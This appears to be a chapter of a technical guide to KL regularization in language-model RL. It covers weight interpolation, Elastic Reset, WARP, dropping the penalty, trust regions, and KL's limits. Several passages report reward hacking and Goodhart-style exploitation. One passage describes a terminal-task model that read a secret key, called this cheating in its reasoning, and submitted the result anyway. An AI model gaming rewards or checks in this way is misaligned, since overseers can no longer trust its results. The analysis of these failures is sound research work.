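On the summarization task, averaged over three seeds, HyPO improved quality while cutting the KL by 40% and 29%. This is the strongest evidence here that the missing term matters. DPO lowered Llama 3 8B's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09.

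HyPO still won less often than PPO had in comparable experiments. It can keep the policy away from unfamiliar replies but can't learn which of them are good. Learning that requires a person or a model to label fresh replies, as in the online training that beat offline training at equal KL in Tang and colleagues' comparison. Sampling also takes time, and avoiding it was one of the reasons to use DPO.

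If a developer has enough compute to sample, I would try the reverse KL term first. Otherwise, dropping near-identical pairs and adding a small likelihood term are precautions that take little compute. Both address the chosen reply's probability, which IPO and the chi-squared loss do not.

### What to log during a run

People training with DPO usually track the loss, the reward margin, and how often the implicit reward ranks the chosen reply higher. None of these metrics would reveal a problem in the −20 and −60 example. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rate had little or no relationship to either the loss or the ranking accuracy among models of the same size.

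It is better to log the chosen and rejected log ratios separately, on held-out pairs, per reply and per token. If the reference model generated both replies, the negative of the average over all the log ratios estimates the forward KL. The example pair would contribute 40 nats. If other models generated the replies, this number no longer estimates a KL, but its trend is still useful.

Forward KL can miss new behavior, so the run also needs samples from the policy. Every few hundred steps, the code can generate replies to a fixed set of held-out prompts and average the whole-reply $k_1$ over them. A judge or human raters can evaluate the same replies. Checks should be frequent in the first quarter of the first pass, when many of Rafailov and colleagues' runs peaked, and the code should save checkpoints from that period.

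Someone should also read the samples, or sort them with a classifier, because log ratios don't show where the probability went. For safety training, that means tracking the refusal rate. One pass through the data before training is enough to compute the similarity scores and find the pairs most likely to cause trouble.

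## Anchoring the weights instead of the outputs

A KL penalty discourages changes to the probabilities of the policy's replies. Developers can also keep a model near its starting point by directly changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They can average the trained weights with the initial ones or reset them partway through a run. The KL penalty applies only to replies to the training prompts, which is probably why a larger β did so little for InstructGPT's reading comprehension. Moving the weights back toward their initial values affects the model's behavior on every prompt.

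### Interpolating between two models

Let $\theta_0$ be the initial weights and $\theta_T$ the trained ones. The models on the straight line between them are

$$\theta_\eta = \theta_0 + \eta\,(\theta_T - \theta_0), \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 1$$

With η = 0.3, each weight keeps 30% of the change that training made to it. Building such a model requires no further training, and running it takes no more compute than running either endpoint.

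When two models come from the same pretrained model, researchers have often found that performance stays high all along the line between their weights, even though a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. This property is called linear mode connectivity. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, attribute it to the shared pretraining, which keeps the fine-tuned models in one region of weight space.

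In the simplest case, a network's logits change in proportion to its weights, so interpolating the weights has the same effect as mixing the two models' logits at decoding time. Setting η = 0.5 then acts like doubling β. In the earlier three-reply example, the model halfway between the reference and the β = 0.25 target would be the β = 0.5 target, which keeps 62% of the reward gain with 44% of the KL. Real networks only approximate this, but *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* suggests combining weights as a substitute that takes less computation than combining logits, an operation that *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) also uses.

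For small changes, the reward gain is proportional to η and the KL to η². A model at η = 0.3 should therefore keep about 30% of the gain with 9% of the KL, and almost any training run would produce a curve of this shape. A harder test is whether the interpolated models beat the intermediate checkpoints from the run that produced $\theta_T$.

Interpolation usually fails when the models don't share a starting point, because networks trained separately from scratch usually arrange their hidden units differently. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units. Each multiplies the input by one weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies what remains by a second weight. The network then adds the two results. If the first unit's weights are both 1 and the second's are both −1, the output always equals the input. Swapping the units doesn't change what the network computes, but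 averaging the original with the swapped version makes every weight zero, so the output is always zero. Methods for lining up the units exist, but Ramé and colleagues describe them as complex and less robust.

Even when two models start from the same weights, models interpolated between them may still perform poorly, so developers should test several values of η. Interpolation also scales down good and bad changes alike. If training taught a model both to refuse dangerous requests and to pad its answers, moving its weights back toward their earlier values weakens both habits.

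In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024), Lin and colleagues used merging to reduce the loss of earlier abilities. According to Ramé and colleagues, Lin's group argues that moving the weights back toward their starting values gives the network more varied features, which helps it balance general ability against the new task. Lin's group did not merge several policies or repeat the process, so their approach needs only one reinforcement learning run.

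### Elastic Reset

The step back can also happen during training. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, keep a running average $\bar\theta$ of the policy's weights, which starts at $\theta_0$. After each update to the policy θ, the code sets

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow d\,\bar\theta + (1-d)\,\theta$$

where the decay $d$ is 0.99 or 0.995. At fixed intervals it replaces the policy with the running average, then sets the average back to $\theta_0$. With PPO, it keeps the network that predicts scores, which helps the policy recover. (The reference resets that Ackermann and colleagues tested leave the policy where it is and move the reference instead.)

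In the first experiment, one small model translated French into English and a second translated that English into German. Training used only French and German text, so the intermediate English could drift. Noukhovitch and colleagues scored both the English and the German with BLEU, which measures similarity to human translations, and averaged the results over five seeds.

| Method | German (task) | English (drift) |
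|---|---|---|
| French-to-English model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| No protection | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Extra training on French–English pairs | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Elastic Reset, with β = 0.001 | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset lost 0.3 points on German and kept the English as good as the frozen model's. The KL penalty was a weak baseline, though, because it held the policy near a language model of English rather than a copy of the translator, so it favored plausible English whether or not that English matched the French. The last reset also came at step 46,000 of 50,000, so the final scores were measured soon after the reset had moved the policy back. Still, in a plot of the best checkpoints from the whole run, Elastic Reset did better at every task score it reached.

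The second experiment trained a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. It measured drift by perplexity on real reviews, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting them. PPO with a KL penalty ended with a sentiment score of 0.596 and a perplexity of 33.45. Elastic Reset ended at 0.611 and 33.32, but the differences are within the error bars. The training curves differed more clearly, with Elastic Reset showing a better trade-off between sentiment and drift throughout. Even without the KL penalty (β = 0), it matched PPO's best curve, which is the most direct evidence in the paper that resets can replace the penalty.

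The largest test used LLaMA-7B, trained to answer technical questions from Stack Exchange with β = 0.02 for both methods. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | PPO | Elastic Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gain | 0 | 0.81 ± 0.06 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Perplexity | 4.43 | 4.62 | 4.57 |
| HumanEval, one try | 11.0% | 7.8% | 11.0% |
| HumanEval, ten tries | 12.7% | 10.7% | 13.0% |

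On a plot of reward against KL from the initial model, Elastic Reset matched PPO or did slightly worse at low rewards, and did much better at high ones. The retained programming ability is encouraging, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, so PPO's drop in single-try performance amounts to about five of them. The ± figures measure disagreement among three reward models, not variation between training runs. The models differ only in random seed, so they may share flaws that the policy can exploit. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that they had no gold reward model and that their measurements could hide overoptimization.

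Anyone who reimplements the method should check how often the code updates the average. With a decay of 0.995, the initial model's share of the average falls below 1% after 1,000 updates, and the resets were more than 20,000 policy updates apart. If the code updates the average after every policy update, as the paper describes, a reset undoes only about the last 200 updates, and returning the average to $\theta_0$ should hardly matter by the next reset. Yet leaving out this step changed the results on film reviews, which suggests the code may update the average less often. Noukhovitch and colleagues found the method robust to the decay but sensitive to the reset interval, which they chose by watching for signs of overfitting.

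### WARP

Ramé and colleagues combine three uses of averaging in a method called weight averaged rewarded policies (WARP). It keeps an ordinary KL penalty during training but replaces the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy's own weights:

$$\theta_{\text{ema}} \leftarrow (1-\mu)\,\theta_{\text{ema}} + \mu\,\theta$$

With μ = 0.01, this anchor trails a steadily moving policy by about 100 updates. Early in training, the anchor is close to the initial model, so the penalty behaves as usual. Later, the penalty mainly limits how fast the policy moves. If the policy stopped changing, the anchor would catch up and the penalty would vanish, as in He and colleagues' two-part penalty with α = 0. Something else therefore has to limit the policy's total distance from the initial model.

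The next operation merges policies from separate runs, which differ only in the order of their prompts. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the changes that two runs made to the initial weights, and let Ω be the angle between them. The merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{slerp}} = \theta_{\text{init}} + \frac{\sin[(1-\lambda)\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_1 + \frac{\sin[\lambda\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_2$$

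This is spherical interpolation, which the code applies to each layer separately with λ = 0.5. Ramé and colleagues found that the two changes are almost at right angles, so each gets a weight of 0.71 and the merged change is as long as the originals. Plain averaging gives each a weight of 0.5, which shrinks the merged change to 71% of that length and so pulls the model toward its starting point.

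A rough calculation shows why merging can help. Suppose the reward gain is proportional to how far the weights move in one useful direction, and the KL is proportional to the squared length of the whole change. If two runs produce weight changes that are equally long, equally good and at right angles to each other, averaging them keeps the reward gain of one run at half its KL. Spherical interpolation gives 1.41 times one run's gain at the same KL as that run. In the experiments, spherical interpolation raised the reward with a slight increase in KL, while plain averaging lowered the KL and had less effect on the reward.

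Finally, WARP interpolates from the merged model back toward the initial one. The model at η = 0.3 can serve as the starting point for another round of all three operations.

Ramé and colleagues tested WARP on Gemma 7B with conversation prompts and a simpler algorithm than PPO. They first compared the moving anchor with fixed ones, plotting reward against KL from the initial model. With a fixed anchor and β = 0.1, the reward leveled off at about −0.62. With β = 0.01, it matched the moving anchor's reward at low KL but leveled off at about −0.46, while the moving anchor reached a higher reward. They give μ as 0.01 in their general settings but 0.1 for this comparison. Since a moving anchor relaxes the penalty as training goes on, a fixed anchor with a falling β would be a fairer comparison.

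After two policies were merged and interpolated back toward the initial weights, the resulting models had higher reward at the same KL than either training run. Training for longer improved the results even at low KL, as long as a smaller η was used afterwards. For a given KL budget, it was therefore better to train past the budget and interpolate back than to stop on reaching it. Merging more policies, up to five, further increased the reward at a given KL.

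These plots use the reward that training optimized. Ramé and colleagues had no gold reward model because they trained against the largest reward model available. They warn that this model is accurate only at low KL. Side-by-side comparisons with other companies' models are a useful check. In these comparisons, a better reply scores from 0.5 (slightly better) to 1.5 (much better), and a worse reply gets a negative score.

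| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, Google's released model | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with a moving anchor | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, one round | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, three rounds | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, five rounds | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The moving anchor alone did no better than the released model, so the improvement came from the merging and the steps back, or from the extra training they involve. Three rounds take 46,000 training steps across six runs, about five times as many as the single run, and the table includes no policy trained with that much compute but without merging.

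After three rounds, WARP also beat the released Gemma 7B 1.1 on all six standard benchmarks, including by 11.2 points on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and 1.2 on general knowledge (MMLU). WARP didn't start from that model, which was trained separately, so these scores don't show how much ability the averaging preserved.

### When weight distance and output distance disagree

The network with swapped units gives the same outputs as the original, although its weights are the negatives of the original's. The swap would add nothing to a KL penalty, but a limit on weight distance would forbid it.

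The opposite happened in Ramé and colleagues' run without a penalty, which reached a KL of 200 nats after about 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Their optimizer, Adam, typically changes a weight by at most about the learning rate per step, so few weights could have moved by much more than 0.001. Changes this small can still alter the outputs greatly when billions of them all raise the same reward.

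Weight distance is therefore a poor substitute for KL as a measurement. In the digit experiment in *RL's Razor*, it also predicted forgetting much less well than KL did. Interpolation can still work well because it moves the weights back along the overall direction of training, which usually brings the outputs back toward the initial model's. A penalty on the length of the change would lack that advantage because it treats every direction in weight space alike.

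Weight averaging can also be used to allow a larger KL. Chegini et al. (2024), in *Model Soup for Better RLHF*, keep the KL penalty but use a weight-averaged model as the reference. Their policies could move further in KL without becoming unstable, and they beat ordinary PPO with Llama-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B.

### What each method costs

| Method | Extra memory in training | Extra training | Main settings |
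|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | A frozen reference that scores every reply | A run for each β tried | β |
| One step back after training | None; the initial weights can stay on disk | None | η |
| Elastic Reset | A running average, which can stay in ordinary CPU memory | Time to recover after resets | Decay, reset interval, β if kept |
| WARP | A moving anchor in place of the frozen reference | At least two runs per round | β, μ, η, number of policies and rounds |

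Elastic Reset avoids running the reference model only if the developer drops the KL penalty, but Noukhovitch and colleagues got their best results with a small penalty. If training updates only small adapter matrices, as in their LLaMA experiment, the developer needs to keep a running average of only those matrices.

A developer with one finished policy can start with the single step back toward the initial weights. Trying six values of η, such as the 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 that Ramé and colleagues used, requires only evaluation, not more training. The developer should test each model on the old benchmarks and with fresh human or gold-model judgments, as well as on the training reward, because a smaller η may restore an old skill and remove a new one.

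## Deciding whether to drop the penalty

Developers can also remove the penalty by setting β to zero. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training still used a small penalty, but several open recipes for reasoning models dropped it during 2025, and some of the largest recipes of 2026 also omit it. The reasons for dropping it apply much better to some kinds of training than to others.

### Why reasoning recipes removed it

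*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an open recipe for training models to reason at length, drops the penalty because such a model has to move far from where it started. For example, if the policy differs from the reference by about 0.01 nats per token, a 10,000-token solution has a KL of about 100 nats. With DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, summed over the reply, the penalty would be about 4, while the reward for a correct answer is typically 1. With β = 0.001, the penalty would be about 0.1, so small that removing it may change little.

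*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO, bases the decision on the type of reward. Unlike a reward model, a rule that compares the final answer with the correct one works equally well on unfamiliar text, so there is less reason to keep the policy close to the reference model. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) trained base models using ordinary PPO with such a rule and no KL penalty, and performance kept improving as training continued.

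Later recipes also dropped the penalty. The Allen Institute left it out of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reports that the model improved faster during reinforcement learning without the KL term. Lambert reports that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. These models are trained partly to act, and *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning stage in which the model interacts with real and synthetic environments.

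In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal, with up to 64 tool calls and 65,536 tokens per attempt. Training often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but lowered the reward overall, so they left it out of the final recipe (β = 0). They give no figures for either effect.

The lower reward is also hard to interpret, because it was the reward used in training. In a later audit, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol judged that the automatic check was too weak in 76.4% of the 14,601 tasks, and that another 10.9% gave away the answer. Ivison and colleagues repaired most of these tasks, but only after trying the penalty. Some of the extra reward earned without the penalty may therefore have come from incomplete solutions. The policy did learn real skills without the penalty, though. The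 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate set of terminal tasks, rose from 16.1% to 28.8%.

Dropping the reference model also saves memory and computation, but the saving can be modest. A frozen 9-billion-parameter model takes 18 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision, and scoring a reply with it takes roughly a quarter to a third as much computation as training on that reply. Ivison and colleagues typically used two machines for training and six for generating text, so a reference model would have added about 6% to 8% to the total computation.

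### Recipes that kept it

*ProRL* (2025), from NVIDIA, kept the penalty through more than 2,000 steps of training on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It argues that most recipes without a penalty start from base models, whereas its own starting model could already reason coherently, so it was useful to keep the policy close to it. Over a long run, the penalty can dominate the loss and stall progress, so the recipe periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and resets the optimizer.

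*ProRL* is only a partial counterexample, because each reset lets the policy move further from the original model. With resets, the penalty mostly limits how far the policy moves between them. *ProRL* also adopted *DAPO*'s changes to clipping and sampling, so its results don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) also keeps a KL term but varies its strength by subject, and reports that a weak penalty or none can improve results in mathematics. It multiplies $k_3$ by the importance ratio, which restores the half of each token's gradient that is normally missing when $k_3$ is used in the loss.

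### Drift from the policy that wrote the replies

A run with β = 0 can still have strict limits on how the policy changes. PPO uses clipping to limit drift from the policy that generated the current batch, rather than from the initial model. It does this because it trains on that batch, which becomes a poor basis for updates once the policy behaves differently from the one that generated it.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that PPO measures this drift badly. PPO uses the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, and stops moving the probability further once the ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. The paper's method, DPPO, instead uses a divergence between the old and new models' predictions, such as the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all tokens. To save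 memory, the code can approximate this with the change in the sampled token's probability alone. If the divergence exceeds a threshold and the update would increase it further, the code skips that token.

The table applies both rules to two examples from the paper, with the threshold of 0.1 that Ivison and colleagues used.

| Token's probability | Ratio | PPO's clip | Change in probability | DPPO's mask |
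|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | Stops further increase | 0.0099 | Allows it |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | Allows further decrease | 0.19 | Stops it |

PPO's clip restricts updates to rare tokens even when little probability mass has moved, and it can allow large changes to common ones. When Qi and colleagues removed the clip only for tokens with a probability below 0.1, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned faster.

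A limit on drift from the sampler can't replace a limit on total drift. If each update may change a token's probability by 0.1, five updates can raise the probability of the row of exclamation marks from 1% to 51% without breaking the limit. A weak KL penalty, in turn, does little to stop a single bad update. If there are two possible tokens and an update lowers the probability of one from the reference's 0.99 to 0.80, the KL is 0.43 nats, and at β = 0.001 the penalty is only 0.0004.

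### Why long tool-using runs changed the priority

Developers usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and train with another. The two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, even with identical weights. In most models this mismatch does little harm over a short reply, but some design details make it much worse. The model in *GLM-5* attends to the earlier tokens it selects as most relevant, and software that made this selection inconsistently ruined training within a few steps. Ivison and colleagues reduced the mismatch in Qwen 3.5 by computing the network's last layer at higher precision.

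Long attempts also take very different amounts of time, so developers run generation and training asynchronously rather than leave machines idle. One attempt may then contain text from several versions of the policy. *GLM-5* discards attempts whose oldest part is too far out of date, and skips tokens whose probability has changed too much since the sampler generated them. It also keeps the exact tokens the sampler produced, because converting them to text and back can split words differently and attach the reward to the wrong tokens.

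Tool use probably adds to the problem, because a small change in an early command can bring back different output, which changes everything the model writes afterwards. Ivison and colleagues saw no instability in pilot runs with fewer than five turns, where a turn is one stretch of the model's writing between tool results. The instability grew worse beyond ten turns, and their terminal tasks often needed more than 20.

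Qi and colleagues' theory points the same way. Training estimates how much an update will improve the policy from text that the sampler wrote. They prove that the true improvement can fall short of this estimate by at most

$$2\,\xi\, T(T-1)\, D^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $D$ is the largest total variation at any position, and $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward. For the same guarantee, a reply ten times as long needs a $D$ about a tenth as large. The bound is very loose, however. With rewards between −1 and 1, 1,000 tokens and $D$ = 0.001, it is already about 2, the whole range of the reward. It shows why length matters but can't be used to choose a threshold.

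Their experiments are more useful for that. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods with no limit on drift from the sampler collapsed as the gap between the two programs grew, even at a very low learning rate. DPPO stayed stable and came close to 100%.

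The limit also has to use the sampler's original probabilities. Many codebases recompute them with the training program, which hides the mismatch between the sampler and the training program. When Qi and colleagues switched DPPO to recomputed probabilities and changed nothing else, training collapsed. Keeping the original probabilities also avoids a pass through the model, which they say can cut training compute by about 25%.

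The instability came from at most 0.5% of updates, those where training lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 in attempts with below-average rewards. Blocking only these updates kept an otherwise unlimited method stable. The experiment compares ways of limiting drift from the sampler and includes no penalty toward the initial model, so it doesn't show how such limits and the penalty work together. In Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs, a KL penalty with β = 0.005 prevented instability, which suggests that the penalty can partly serve the same purpose.

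### Choosing for a particular run

The type of reward should decide the starting value of β, because it determines how much there is to exploit.

| Reward | Starting value of β | Reason to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Positive, chosen by a sweep | Early stopping gives equally good human or gold scores |
| Judge model | Positive, with a different judge for evaluation | The judge resists deliberate attempts to fool it |
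| Rule | Zero | The policy exploits the check, or training collapses despite limits on drift from the sampler |
| Mixture | Positive where a learned score counts, zero elsewhere | The learned score hardly affects which replies win |

The main evidence for keeping the penalty when training against a reward model comes from Ackermann and colleagues, who found that it beat unregularized training at every model size. Gao and colleagues found no benefit beyond early stopping, so a developer who can measure true quality often during training may not need it. A developer could also change the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses no explicit KL penalty and adds a bonus that hedges against errors in the reward model. Its gold reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. Because these are peaks,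 a developer would still need to know when to stop training.

DPPO also works with reward models, but it does not protect against reward hacking. In two RLHF experiments, it raised the learned reward faster than GRPO and to a higher level, but a better optimizer would also exploit a flaw in the reward model sooner. One of the resulting models won 80.9% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons after adjustment for length. A language model judges that benchmark, so the result is weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

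Judge models vary too much for one rule about the penalty to suit them all. *GLM-5* describes them as harder to exploit than ordinary reward models but noisier, although the small judge in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment was easy to exploit. The penalty helped with that judge but not with the larger one that Liu, Yu and colleagues used. A penalty is a sensible default, but replacing a weak judge will probably help more than adding a penalty.

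When a rule checks the answers, the evidence favors starting with β at zero. In that setting, the penalty lowered accuracy in Ackermann and colleagues' smaller model. However, most of the direct comparisons use mathematics, where a checker only has to recognize a correct final answer. Tests for terminal tasks leave far more room for error, as the audit of Ivison and colleagues' data shows. Their trained model also sometimes cheated knowingly. In a code-breaking task, it read the secret key from memory, called this cheating in its reasoning, and submitted the result anyway. The benchmark's tests gave that attempt no credit, but a weaker test in training could have rewarded it. Reading a sample of the highest-scoring attempts is a better first response to such cheating than raising β.

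When a reward has several parts, the part that drives learning can change during training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a style model adds up to 0.5. At first, correct replies score highest. Once all eight replies in a group are correct, only their style scores differ. If the standard deviation of those scores is 0.05, GRPO's usual normalization makes the differences 20 times larger, and the policy learns entirely from the part of the reward that is easiest to exploit. Subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation, as Ivison and colleagues do, avoids this magnification. *DeepSeek-V3.2*'s practice supports setting β separately for each kind of prompt, but a controlled comparison with a single β would be better evidence.

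For short replies that the current policy has just written, PPO's clip is usually enough. Before adding a penalty toward the initial model in a long or asynchronous run, the developer should keep the sampler's probabilities, limit drift from them, and discard very old attempts. If training still collapses, a small KL penalty is worth trying, and the developer should compare runs with and without it on a separate benchmark as well as on training reward.

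Logging the KL from the initial model is useful even at β = 0. Scoring a few hundred replies at each checkpoint is enough, so the reference model needn't stay in memory. Lambert shows a healthy run of this kind with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, in which the KL rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed. Entropy is a less reliable warning sign for agents. Wang, Gui and colleagues found in *RAGEN-2* that a model's reasoning can keep a stable entropy while following templates that ignore the prompt. A simple check is to swap the reasoning between two prompts and see whether it fits the wrong prompt equally well.

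Chen and colleagues' GRPO models mostly kept their other abilities at β = 0, which weakens the case for using a penalty to preserve them. Ivison and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model even improved on tasks it hadn't trained on, from 44.0% to 53.5% on fixing real software bugs and from 73.3% to 91.1% on competition mathematics with terminal access. But both tests require much the same skills as the training did, so they provide little evidence about translation or ordinary conversation.

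If benchmarks do show a loss, *GLM-5* offers a way to repair it afterwards. Its last training stage takes checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers and has the model write replies to the prompts those teachers trained on. In place of a reward, each token gets

$$\ln \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi(y_t \mid c_t)}$$

This is $-k_1$ with the teacher as the reference, so the stage lowers the reverse KL to each teacher, token by token. Unlike an ordinary penalty, the stage measures the KL on prompts that call for the old skills, and it lets the earlier stages run without a reference model. It can restore an ability only if some saved checkpoint still has it and the chosen prompts exercise it.

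## What a KL number says about humanlike behaviour

A small average KL does not guarantee that the policy behaves like the reference model, or that the reference model behaves like people. Both would have to be true for the policy to still behave like the human writing it first learned from, which is what developers may take a small KL to mean.

### Rare acts and common habits

Suppose the reference invents a test result once in a million replies, and training raises the rate to once in a hundred. If nothing else changes, the KL is

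$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.092 - 0.010 = 0.082$$

At β = 0.05, the KL penalty lowers the reward by 0.004 when the number of invented results rises from about one to about 10,000 per million replies.

A harmless change of style can have a much larger KL than the invented results. If, at each of nine points in a 500-token reply, a policy always uses the same one of three wordings that the reference uses equally often, the KL is 9 ln 3, or about 10 nats. That is only 0.02 nats per token, but it is 120 times the KL of the invented results.

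| New rate of a one-in-a-million act | KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.06 |
| 1 in 2 | 6.2 |
| Every reply | 13.8 |

Differences in style also dominate when researchers search real models for their largest disagreements. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) looked for the tokens where two models had the highest KL relative to their entropies. In its examples, one model put double dollar signs around mathematics where the other used single ones, and one used headings where the other used bold text. The search found no differences in behavior more interesting than these.

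The table also gives upper limits, because the KL over whole replies is at least as large as the KL for any single yes-or-no fact about them. If the total is 0.08 nats, an act that the reference performs once in a million replies can appear in at most about 1% of the trained model's replies to the same prompts. At 10 nats the limit is 76%. *TMS* (2026) gives a more general bound, in which the average of any score between 0 and 1 changes by at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This bound is uninformative above 0.5 nats, where it exceeds 1.

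### Unlimited reward at almost no KL

A small KL may not limit how far a policy can exploit the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as true value plus an error, and study what happens when the error is occasionally enormous. The result depends on the error's tail, meaning how fast the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks as $t$ grows. A tail is heavy if that chance shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$, and light otherwise. The normal distribution, for example, has a light tail.

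The proof constructs a policy that raises the total probability of replies scoring above a high threshold $t$ to $10/t$ and scales down all the others. These replies each score more than $t$, so the average reward rises by about 10 or more, whatever the threshold. The KL depends on how rare those replies were under the reference. The last two columns compare a heavy tail with a light one.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of the policy's replies above $t$ | KL if the reference's share is $1/t^3$ | KL if it is $e^{-t}$ |
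|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL shrinks toward zero while the gain stays at 10 or more. The 10 was arbitrary, so for any proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that reward within that limit. If true value has a light tail, a KL near zero also keeps average true value close to the reference's level, so nearly all the extra reward is error. The formula for the target also fails, because $Z$ is infinite and no policy is optimal at any β.

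The theorem is about which policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow.

The outlook is much better if the error has light tails and is independent of true value. If true value also has no upper limit, the target's average true value grows without limit as β falls.

Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. The standard deviation was 2 for true value and 1 for the error. True value kept rising when the error was normal. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, in five of six cases it peaked at around 100 or 1,000 draws and then fell.

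Independence matters as much as the tail. In one of their examples, the reward model is exactly right about unusually good and unusually bad replies but makes large, normally distributed errors on the middling ones, those within one standard deviation of average. The highest scores then go to middling replies. However strict the selection, true value ends up no more than one standard deviation above average. (The paper gives the limit as zero, but it is one, because the better middling replies need less luck to score highly.)

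To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, and so did the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. The distribution of Starling's scores for random strings was ambiguous.

They also searched directly for token strings that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.2377, but its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that writes this string 1% of the time and otherwise matches Llama has a KL of 13.35 nats. By the paper's formula, its average reward rises by 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), or 0.019, where 0.3329 is Llama's average reward. The paper prints 0.0257, which would be right if Llama's average were −0.3329. Both gains are tiny. A policy that keeps only the top one in 630,000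 of Llama's replies has the same KL, and with normally distributed rewards it would raise the average by nearly five standard deviations.

These measurements are mildly reassuring. A light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings. The errors are also probably not independent of true value. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall under heavy optimization, which would not happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent.

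Kwa and colleagues did produce the failure with PPO, but only by adding an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often a reply used the word "the". Although the run adjusted β toward a KL target of 0.5, the proxy reward passed a billion and the replies filled up with "the". Clipping the reward would have prevented this, and the theorem can't apply to a bounded reward such as a right-or-wrong check. But clipping is risky where true value is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to avoid huge losses.

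### Where in a reply the change falls

Averaging KL over tokens can also make a large change in behavior look small. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with the pretrained models they were built from, measuring the KL at each token of harmful answers to 330 dangerous requests. The KL was far higher over the first few tokens than later. Another model wrote the answers, so this is not the KL that a training penalty would measure.

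The opening words of a reply largely determine the rest. The pretrained Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. Eliminating harmful answers entirely can take a KL divergence of as little as 1.2 nats per reply, because the pretrained model already answers safely 31.4% of the time. Averaged over a 325-token refusal, that is less than 0.004 nats per token.

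Reasoning models show a similar concentration. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning. It measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that never exceeds ln 2. The divergence was near zero at over 83% of tokens for a model trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at over 98% for SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained model.

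The team then had the original model write solutions to competition problems, but let the SimpleRL model choose the token wherever the two disagreed strongly. Changing about 38 tokens per solution, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, which matched the SimpleRL model. When the SimpleRL model wrote the solutions instead, replacing about 29 of its tokens with the original model's choices removed the gain. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader.

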